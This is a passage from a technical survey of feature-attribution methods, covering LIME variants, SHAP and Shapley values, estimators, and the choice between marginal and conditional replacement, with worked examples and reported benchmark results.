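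Gaudel and colleagues instead let features be partly present. They fade image segments slightly towards black, by an amount set by σ, so a narrow kernel produces small changes instead of none. As σ approaches zero, the coefficients approach the slope of the model's output. The method doesn't work for text, because a word can't be 90% present, and it gives coefficients of zero for models such as random forests, whose output changes in steps.

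In the simulations in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), narrower kernels recovered the structure built into the data more clearly than wider ones. The researchers could tell only because they knew that structure, and they report no widely accepted criterion for setting the kernel width on real data, where the structure is unknown.

### Segmentation and the many variants

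With images, LIME's features are segments of the picture, and these can change from run to run. The package picks a random seed for the segmentation algorithm unless the user sets one. The type of segmentation also affects the explanation, as Telnoff and colleagues found with scanned documents. Some variants try to find better segments. DSEG-LIME, for example, uses a large pretrained segmentation model and arranges its segments in a hierarchy, from whole objects down to their parts.

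Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey nearly fifty LIME variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and sort them by the step they change and the problem they address. About twenty try to reduce instability. Many change how the samples are drawn, such as by using real training examples or a generative model, and others change the weights, the surrogate or the way results are displayed. The names are little help in choosing a variant because some differ only in capitalization or a hyphen, as with S-LIME and s-LIME, or GLIME, gLIME and G-LIME.

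Knab and colleagues found no agreed way to evaluate LIME variants. Half of the variants had no public code, and many papers compared theirs only with the original LIME. When papers included another variant, it was often S-LIME or BayLIME, whose code is available. The published results therefore show that many variants improve on the 2016 method in their own papers' tests, but not which variant is best. The papers also tend to measure different things. Stability is the easiest property to improve in isolation, because a method that always returned the same list of features would be perfectly stable.

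Recent work continues to replace the linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its non-linear version, HF-LIME, had significantly lower error than LIME on all the datasets and classifiers it tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-like neural network as the surrogate and measures how well the surrogate matches the model, how much repeated runs agree, and how similar the explanations of neighbouring inputs are.

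A more flexible surrogate could reproduce all eight scores for the support-desk message and capture the redundancy between "refund" and "reimburse". But it would need terms for combinations of words, and a user who wants one number per word would still have to decide how to divide those terms among the individual words.

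## SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores each feature by its average effect over all possible orders of adding the features to an empty input. This average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for cooperative games. Sarpong and Commey point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used it to explain single predictions by 2010. The Shapley value became a standard tool after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that a regression much like LIME's can estimate it.

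### Averaging over every order

Take the support-desk message again. Start with no words, add the three words one at a time, and record how much each raises the urgency score. Three words have six possible orders:

| Order of adding | "refund" adds | "reimburse" adds | "urgent" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund, reimburse, urgent | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| refund, urgent, reimburse | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
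| reimburse, refund, urgent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| reimburse, urgent, refund | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| urgent, refund, reimburse | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| urgent, reimburse, refund | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.233** | **0.233** | **0.133** |

Whichever synonym comes first gets all the credit for asking for money, and each comes first in half of the orders. The averages add up to 0.60 because every row goes from 0.10 for the empty message to 0.70 for the full message.

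Orders that place the same words before "refund" give it the same step, so the formula groups them by coalition:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. The bracket is the *marginal contribution* of feature i to coalition S, the change in output when i joins S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For "refund", the formula gives 0.40/3 + 0/6 + 0.60/6 + 0/3 = 0.233.

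The same number can be calculated from the interactions behind the occlusion scores. Occlusion counts each interaction in full for every word involved, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally among those words. "Refund" therefore gets 0.40 − 0.40/2 + 0.20/2 − 0.20/3 = 0.233.

| Method | "refund" | "reimburse" | "urgent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
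| Shapley value | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.60 |

Occlusion measures only the contribution a word makes when it is added last, after every other word is present. LIME with equal weights averages the same four marginal contributions as the Shapley value but counts each coalition equally. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. For "refund", it is 0.25, close to the Shapley value of 0.233. Occlusion gives "refund" a value of 0, because deleting it from the full message doesn't change the output.

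### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that consist of a starting value φ₀ plus one score for each feature that is present. LIME and five other methods they examined have this form. They then asked for three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output for the intact input.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
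- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's score does not fall.

They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. Missingness excludes little, since all six methods already satisfied it. Local accuracy excludes more, including LIME's fit, which predicts 0.80 for a message that scored 0.70, and the occlusion scores, which account for only 0.20 of the 0.60 that needs explaining.

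Sarpong and Commey outline the classic uniqueness proof, which starts from Shapley's own conditions. Any value function is a sum of simpler ones, each of which equals a fixed amount when all the features in a particular group are present and zero otherwise. Features outside the group don't affect this value, so they must get a score of zero. Features in the group are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares of the fixed amount. If the scores for a sum of value functions must equal the sum of their scores, only one set of scores is possible for the original function.

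However, the theorem assumes that the value function is fixed. A different baseline gives different coalition values, and therefore different Shapley values with the same three properties. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets 0.5, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use, so the uniqueness of the Shapley value is a weaker reason to use SHAP than it seems. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected output given the known features, but their practical estimates usually treat the features as independent, so they can differ from that expectation when features are correlated.

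### How a regression recovers the average

Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, follows LIME's procedure of running random coalitions and fitting a linear model. It drops the penalty on the coefficients and weights each coalition by the *Shapley kernel*:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weight is infinite. In practice, the regression must match those two outputs exactly, with φ₀ equal to v(none) and the scores adding up to v(all) − v(none).

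For three words, a one-word coalition has weight 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, and a two-word coalition has weight 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3. All six intermediate coalitions count equally. The best fit that matches both ends is

> urgency ≈ 0.10 + 0.233 × "refund" + 0.233 × "reimburse" + 0.133 × "urgent"

These coefficients are the Shapley values, but the fit approximates the software poorly. It predicts 0.47 for "refund" with "urgent", which the software scores at 0.70. The fit isn't meant to be accurate at the intermediate points, so a user shouldn't read the coefficients as a good local model.

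This kernel works because it makes the differences between feature scores in the regression match those in the Shapley value. The scores have a fixed total, so these differences determine them. For two features i and j, coalitions that contain both or neither don't affect φᵢ − φⱼ. The other coalitions form pairs in which the same group S is joined by i in one and by j in the other. In both the regression and the Shapley value, φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of v(S with i) − v(S with j) over these pairs. The Shapley formula gives each pair the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!, and the regression gives it a weight proportional to the kernel at size |S| + 1. Choosing the kernel so that the two agree produces the formula above.

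For "refund" and "urgent", the two matched differences are v(A) − v(C) = 0.40 and v(AB) − v(BC) = −0.20. Their average is 0.10, so "refund" must score 0.10 more than "urgent". "Refund" and "reimburse" must score the same, and all three scores must total 0.60. The only scores that meet these conditions are about 0.233 each for "refund" and "reimburse" and 0.133 for "urgent".

With more features, the weights become very unequal. For a twenty-word input, a one-word coalition has nearly 49,000 times the weight of a ten-word coalition. KernelSHAP isn't local in LIME's sense, because it gives a one-word coalition the same weight as a nineteen-word coalition, whereas LIME gives nearly empty inputs the least weight.

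### Estimating the scores from few runs

*Permutation sampling* follows the definition directly. It adds the features one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over many orders. Once the model has been run on the empty and full inputs, each order of twenty words requires nineteen more runs. A single order is nearly useless because it would give "refund" a score of 0, 0.40 or 0.60, never its Shapley value of 0.233. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it requires four times as many orders.

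KernelSHAP uses each run more efficiently because every coalition's output helps determine every score. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that if the features' effects simply add up, the estimate is exact once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine all the coefficients. KernelSHAP needs more samples when features interact.

Newer estimators choose the coalitions better or model the interactions. LeverageSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but, as *RelShap* (2026) describes, first picks a coalition size with roughly equal probability and then picks a coalition of that size. For a twenty-word input, sampling in proportion to the Shapley kernel would instead produce one-word coalitions about five times as often as ten-word ones. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many runs are enough to keep the regression's secondary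 errors small. The number grows as n(log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP and n(log n)² for LeverageSHAP. The constants are unspecified, so these results can't be used to calculate how many runs a particular input needs.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, add a second model. Their Tree MSR fits decision trees to the sampled outputs and calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of whatever the trees got wrong, using coalitions held back from training, and adds them as a correction. They compared estimators on eight tables of data, with 40 sampled coalitions per feature:

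| Estimator | Mean relative squared error | Square root, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP when there are too few samples to train good trees. Witter and colleagues report that another tree-based method, ProxySPEX, does better than KernelSHAP with up to about five coalitions per feature.

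Many estimators also use *paired sampling*, which runs every coalition together with its complement, the features it leaves out. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Each feature belongs to either the coalition or its complement, so if both outputs rise by the same amount, the effects on the feature's score cancel. Only the difference between the paired outputs matters, and pairing keeps the rest from affecting the regression. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find important combinations of features, then fits a regression with only the combinations that can affect the scores.

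They tested it with about 100 coalitions per feature, or somewhat fewer for the larger tables. The errors below are mean squared errors in units of 0.00001, and are comparable only within a row:

| Model and input | Coalitions | Permutation | LeverageSHAP | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language network, 14 word pieces | 1,440 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Image network, 16 patches | 1,705 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
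| Tree model, 30 columns | 2,281 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Tree model, 79 columns | 5,864 | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight test problems, but six of them used tree models. On the two neural networks, it reduced error by a factor of about two to three relative to LeverageSHAP and came second to Regression MSR, the method family that includes Tree MSR. Tree models are easier for other trees to approximate, and there is already an exact method for computing their Shapley values. A competing estimator in the same test, which assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero, did well on most of the tree models and badly on both networks. For a pipeline built around a neural network, the gains in the first two rows are more relevant.

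These budgets are numbers of coalitions. With a fixed baseline, each coalition takes one pipeline run. But SHAP often averages over *background data*, a set of examples that supply the missing values, and then each coalition takes one run per example. A better estimator reduces the number of coalitions needed, but not the number of runs per coalition. For twenty features at 40 coalitions per feature and one second per run, a fixed baseline takes about 13 minutes, while 100 background examples take about 22 hours.

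### Exact scores for decision trees

TreeSHAP uses the structure of a tree model to avoid sampling coalitions. All coalitions pass through the same few branches of a decision tree, so the algorithm can track how much of the total coalition weight reaches each leaf instead of running the coalitions one by one. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, it takes on the order of 80,000 steps, whereas running every coalition of twenty features would require over a million evaluations.

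TreeSHAP's scores are exact only for the chosen value function. It offers two, which give different scores when features are correlated. It also needs the trees themselves, so black-box access isn't enough. It explains only the tree model, so if an earlier stage turns one "occupation" column into thirty yes-or-no columns, TreeSHAP scores the thirty columns. Other models with known structure have shortcuts too. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. DeepSHAP approximates the scores for neural networks by passing contributions backwards through the layers.

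### Different explanations of the same prediction

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP explanations change between runs. They used four tables: 988 loan applicants, 392 patients tested for diabetes, and two sets of about 45,000 people, one for predicting income and one for predicting serious credit delinquency. They trained five kinds of model on each table. They then kept the trained model fixed and explained each test case five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare. In a separate test, they retrained the model and kept the explainer's settings fixed.

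For KernelSHAP on a neural network designed for tables, the three highest-ranked features differed in 28% of the pairs for loans, 30% for diabetes, 24% for income and 49% for delinquency. The top feature was more stable on the small tables, differing in 4.4% of pairs for loans and 5.9% for diabetes, but it differed in 42.9% for delinquency.

The scores themselves moved much less. The overall distance between two sets of scores almost never exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues derived from random allocations of credit. Much of the disagreement probably comes from features with nearly equal scores swapping ranks. This is reassuring for someone who sees the scores, but less so for a rejected applicant who receives only a list of the main reasons.

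For one loan applicant with a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, no two of the five runs agreed on the top three features. One feature, the number of existing credits, ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The delinquency table has ten features, so KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 coalitions covered all of them, and the disagreement probably came from the choice of background rows. Using 1,600 background rows instead of 100 reduced the disagreement from 49% to 19%, but took sixteen times as many model runs. The loan table has sixteen features, and 1,024 coalitions are a small fraction of the 65,536 possible. Even with all 790 training rows as background, the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks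 under three of the four background methods.

The fourth method, which summarises the background rows with K-means clustering, gave very consistent explanations. But for a decision tree on the delinquency data, its top three features differed from those calculated with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly chosen rows. The summary had changed the value function, so the method was consistently estimating a different set of Shapley values. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the explanation and reporting the spread. A single run over the 9,000 delinquency test cases took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

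Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two small tables, and less on the two large ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models can then rely on either of two features, so any ranking of the two must either reverse between models or be wrong about at least one of them. The only other option is to leave the two features unranked. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line core proof. The result applies to rankings across retrained models. If a deployed model is retrained and its ranking changes, the change may correctly show that the new model works differently.

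### High scores for irrelevant features

Even an exact Shapley value can mislead someone who wants to know which features an output depends on. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raised this objection, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a small example. A classifier takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and otherwise it outputs 0.

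For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Fixing the last three features at 0 guarantees that output whatever the first feature is, and no smaller set of features does. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set that guarantees the output, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet if missing features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first feature has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each.

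They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature got a larger score than a relevant one in at least one of the sixteen input cases. By their figures, this happened in only about 10% of the individual cases, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all in about 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no inputs.

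One reply is that relevance and attribution are different measures and need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that, if so, it is hard to see what meaning a Shapley value could have that would not mislead people. It quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0.

The reply is right about the mathematics. A Shapley value of zero is guaranteed only for a feature that has no effect in any coalition, and the first input does have effects. When the other inputs are unknown, learning that the first is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, because the classifier outputs 1 only when the first input is 0. The score correctly describes a push towards 1 that the other inputs then cancel. But the objection is right that most readers would assume this output depended on the input with the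 largest score, and here it did not. Someone who needs a guarantee should look for a sufficient set of features instead. Sarpong and Commey likewise cite counterexamples showing that Shapley's conditions don't make the scores suitable for choosing which features to keep in a model.

### Inferring behaviour from a score

People also use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed, for example whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP scores can fail to beat random guessing at this. The theorem covers every method with two properties: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average baseline output, and in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's part of the model.

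When a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP score is the model's output for this applicant minus the average output over the background data. Suppose the feature is credit score, and the output rises with it near the applicant's value. Changing the model's outputs only for people with very different credit scores could move the average, and therefore the SHAP score, to any value. The same is true of a model whose output falls near the applicant's value, so both models can have the same SHAP score, and you can't tell from it which one the applicant faces. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features, provided that the model class is flexible enough to contain such models and the background data include values outside the neighbourhood of interest.

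This is a worst-case result, and real training might not produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 examples with each. They moved each tested feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked which direction gave the higher output. SHAP scores predicted the direction little better than chance. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

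Shapley values satisfy the two properties in the theorem, and they still divide the difference between the output and the baseline output by the stated rule. The effect of a small change cannot in general be inferred from that division, although Bilodeau and colleagues note that it can be for linear models. The result is therefore narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

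They also suggest a direct remedy, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Their check used 20 altered copies of the input per feature, which takes less compute than most SHAP estimates when the user cares about only a few features. The theorem doesn't strictly cover words that are either present or deleted, but the Shapley value of "refund" is also a poor guide to the effect of deleting it.

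## What stands in for a removed input

Since most models can't take a missing value, removing a feature means replacing it, usually in one of four ways:

- A *fixed baseline* is the same every time, such as zero, black or the column's average.
- *Marginal* (or *interventional*) replacement draws values from background data and ignores the features left in place.
- *Conditional* replacement draws only values that fit the features left in place.
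- *Generated content* comes from a separate model, which might paint a plausible stretch of wall over a missing picture.

Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional replacement agree only when the features are independent. Features in most real tables are dependent, so the choice of replacement affects the scores.

### Fixed baselines

A fixed baseline takes little compute, but it gives no credit to a feature that already has the baseline value, however much the network relies on it. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) note in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that covering a grey pixel with grey changes nothing. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) found this bias in a network that classifies small photographs, in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. Dark pixels got little credit with an all-black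 baseline, even where they looked important, but got much more when 1,000 random training images were used as baselines.

Choosing another fill colour may not help. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fills in LIME, including black, the average colour of the segment and the average colour of its neighbours. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, none of the eight made the plaster the most important segment. They explain that such fills fail because the new colour can resemble the old one and because the outline of a filled segment can reveal what was there. We can't tell from one photograph how often this happens.

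A baseline can also act as evidence itself. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) explains a network that classifies hair colour in portraits. Black patches pushed the network's predictions towards "black hair", so the scores partly measured how it responds to them.

### Background data and the comparison they make

Averaging over many baselines avoids dependence on one arbitrary value. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show that a marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values calculated against each background row separately. Averaging the rows first and using the result as a single baseline takes less computation, but can give a different answer for a non-linear model. Suppose a model squares its input, and the background values are −1 and 1. The model outputs 1 at both values, but 0 at their average, which is 0. An input of 1 therefore gets an attribution of 1 with the single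 baseline and 0 with the two separate baselines.

The choice of rows also determines the comparison that the scores measure. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a neural network on a US health survey to predict death within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with everyone in the survey, his age and sex had large effects, because many of the others were younger or female. With only older men as the comparison, the effect of sex disappeared, since every replacement value was also "male", and the effect of age shrank. Physical activity counted for much more, because older men are less active than the population as a whole.

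Neither the man nor the network had changed, and both explanations are correct. The first explains why his predicted risk differs from the average person's, and the second why it differs from that of other older men. A doctor advising him would probably want the second. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend grouping the background data by meaningful features that people cannot change, such as age and sex. In their tests, scores based on older men identified what mattered for older men better than scores based on everyone did. However, the tests also replaced removed features with older men's averages, which gave those scores an advantage.

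### Two columns that always agree

The difference between marginal and conditional replacement is easiest to see with two identical features. Suppose the support desk has a web form with a box for billing problems, and its database stores the answer twice, in columns X₁ and X₂. Half the customers tick the box, which sets both columns to 1. The model returns X₁ and ignores X₂. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example in abstract form.

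For a customer who ticked the box, the model returns 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the columns.

| Columns left in place | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for X₂ differs. Marginal replacement keeps X₂ at 1 and draws X₁ from all customers, so X₁ is 0 half the time. Conditional replacement draws X₁ only from customers whose X₂ is 1, and all of them have an X₁ of 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives:

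- Marginal: X₁ gets (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and X₂ gets (0 + 0)/2 = 0.
- Conditional: X₁ gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, and X₂ gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

Conditional replacement therefore gives half the credit to a column that the model never reads. This is consistent with the guarantee that a feature with no effect gets a Shapley value of zero, because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the guarantee applies to the value function, not to the model. In the conditional column of the table, adding X₂ to the empty coalition raises the value.

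Real features are rarely identical, and conditional scores shift gradually as features become more correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, in which every feature averages zero, and explains the input (1, 1, 1). The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3 at any correlation. If x₁ is independent of the other two features, and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5, the conditional scores are 1, 2.25 and 2.75. At a correlation of 1, they are 1, 2.5 and 2.5.

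### What the model uses and what a feature tells us

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement on causal grounds. The inputs to a program cause its output, and to measure the effect of a cause, you set it and leave everything else alone. If you observe that X₂ is 1, you can infer that X₁ is 1 too, but setting X₂ to 1 in the program's input doesn't change X₁. Lundberg and Lee used marginal values only to approximate conditional ones, but on this view the marginal values were the right ones to use, and later attempts to estimate the conditional values more accurately were a mistake.

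Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal replacement came closer to this score than conditional replacement did, but marginal SHAP calculates exactly that formula on a linear model.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither choice is right in general, and illustrate this with two cases. In the first, a logistic regression predicts whether borrowers will default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features by either marginal or conditional scores, then set the top features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is bound to happen in a linear model, because a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in log odds from setting it to its average. The result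 still illustrates a practical point, that changing a feature the model doesn't use won't help an applicant get a loan.

In the second case, a biologist wants to find the genes behind a response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also gave credit to genes that the lasso had ignored. But marginal scores improved when Chen and colleagues instead fitted a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. So a biologist can also solve this problem by changing the model.

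*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a model's outputs match the true probabilities, the v(S) used for conditional scores is the probability of the label given only the features in S. The scores then measure how informative each feature is about the label and do not depend on the model.

The disagreement matters most for features that a model isn't supposed to use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index (BMI). BMI had a marginal score of zero but a substantial conditional score, because it correlates with features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for detecting bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many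 Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider it a fault, because an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses an attribute that it doesn't. Both views are right, but for different questions. An auditor needs marginal replacement to check whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex as an input, and conditional replacement to check whether the model's decisions carry information about sex.

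### Inputs that never occur in use

Marginal replacement has a cost of its own, which is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the web-form example, keeping only X₂ produces records with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, which no customer has. This did no harm because the model ignored X₂. But consider four models that return the same output for every real customer:

| Model | Marginal scores (X₁, X₂) | Conditional scores (X₁, X₂) |
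|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| X₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3X₁ − 2X₂ | 1.5, −1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Unlike conditional scores, marginal scores can distinguish the four models. For the last model, however, they show two large, opposing effects that cancel for every customer. These effects arise because the model returns 3 for (1, 0) and −2 for (0, 1), inputs it will never receive in use. Its accuracy on real customers would not reveal this behaviour. Frye and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, and add that a neural network's outputs far from its training data can be close to arbitrary.

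They also built a test with a known answer. Each of their 10,000 data points had 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. For 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the hidden value. For the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A forest of decision trees learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five highest Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

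The errors arose because filling in features from a point with the opposite hidden value produces a mixture of 0s and 1s, which is what the model had learned to flag. The marginal scores described how the model reacts to such mixtures, but they were a poor guide to why it had flagged this particular point. The conditional scores benefited from Frye and colleagues knowing the formula that generated the data, which users rarely know.

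Researchers have built models that behave differently on perturbed inputs, so that explanations hide what the models rely on in normal use. Even without such intent, replacing an input after it has been encoded can produce numbers that no raw input could yield.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws replacements independently, as marginal replacement does, but averages the output only over the combinations that a second model classifies as realistic. Taufiq and colleagues report that this is less sensitive to correlations than other methods that stay close to the data. However, it can separate two features only if the data contain realistic cases where one varies without the other. In the web-form example, discarding the impossible records leaves only customers with both columns equal,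 so each column gets 0.25 again. A narrower background group is a simpler partial remedy, since combining an older man's record with values from other older men is less likely to produce an absurd record.

### Estimating conditional values

Conditional replacement requires knowing how the missing features vary given the ones that remain, which is hard to estimate. The obvious way is to average the model's output over background rows that match the case on the features kept. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when measurements are precise. If every value in a patient's record is unique, any single feature matches only that record. The first feature added then gets the whole difference from the average output, and the rest get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get the same score, whatever the model does.

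Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated the problem on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, using a linear model that reads only three. Conditional scores gave credit to the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no clear way to decide that.

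A regression can avoid the search for matching rows. The user runs the model on ordinary background rows, then fits a second model to predict the first model's outputs from the features in S alone. The second model's prediction for the case being explained is an estimate of v(S). Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN as the second model in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, and it can make predictions from a new table without further training.

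Their error measure is the average squared difference between the model's output for a complete row and the estimated v(S). On a table of shellfish measurements with an average correlation of 0.89, drawing replacements independently gave an error of 8.68, against 1.14 for TabPFN. On a table of wines with an average correlation of 0.20, the errors were 0.145 for independent replacement and 0.071 for the best method. Because the measure takes conditional values as its target, these errors show how far marginal values are from conditional ones, but they do not show that marginal values misrepresent what the model uses.

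TabPFN was also faster. On a version of the shellfish table with eight features, it took about 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the previous best method. On a census table with 14 features, it took three days instead of 35 but was slightly less accurate. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on ordinary processors.

The regression approach also suits slow pipelines because it never runs the pipeline on an altered input, so the number of runs depends on the size of the background data and not on the number of coalitions. At one second per run, the 3,133 training rows of the shellfish table would take 52 minutes, and the user can reuse the outputs for every later explanation. Marginal replacement with 100 background rows would need about 25,000 runs, or seven hours, for each case. The regression approach only helps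 users who want conditional scores, because one cannot tell from outputs on real rows which of two identical columns the model reads.

### Generated replacements

For images, users can fill the gap with a generative model. Lindl and colleagues put LaMa, a network trained to repair photographs, inside LIME. They measured realism by comparing 50,000 perturbed images with 10,000 real ones, using a score for which lower is better. LaMa's images scored 6.7, and LIME's usual average-colour fill scored 30.5. DeepFill, the older generator in an earlier version of the idea, scored 56.5, so a generator's fill can be less realistic than flat colour. With LaMa, LIME identified the plaster that it had missed with all eight colours.

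A good generator can also fail by putting the removed object back. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa rebuilt the fruit from traces left around the edge of the segment, and the classifier stayed confident. An explanation based on that image would have given the rose hips little importance. When Lindl and colleagues widened the removed area by 8 pixels to hide the traces, LaMa filled in background instead and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. The user therefore also has to choose how far to widen the removed area, and the right value depends on both the segmentation and the generator.

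POMELO, by Ademi and colleagues, goes further and changes the whole image at once. One version uses a normalizing flow, a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers and back without loss. POMELO mixes the portrait's numbers with random ones and converts the result into a new, similar portrait. It then records how much each segment changed and fits LIME's linear surrogate to those amounts. Another version uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the portrait and removes it again with some randomness.

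To check whether the perturbed portraits resembled real ones, they measured how far each set of images lay from the training data in a network's internal features. Lower scores mean a closer match:

| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Real portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Diffusion model filling chosen segments | 418 |
| Segments in their average colour | 423 |
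| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| Photographs of unrelated subjects | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |
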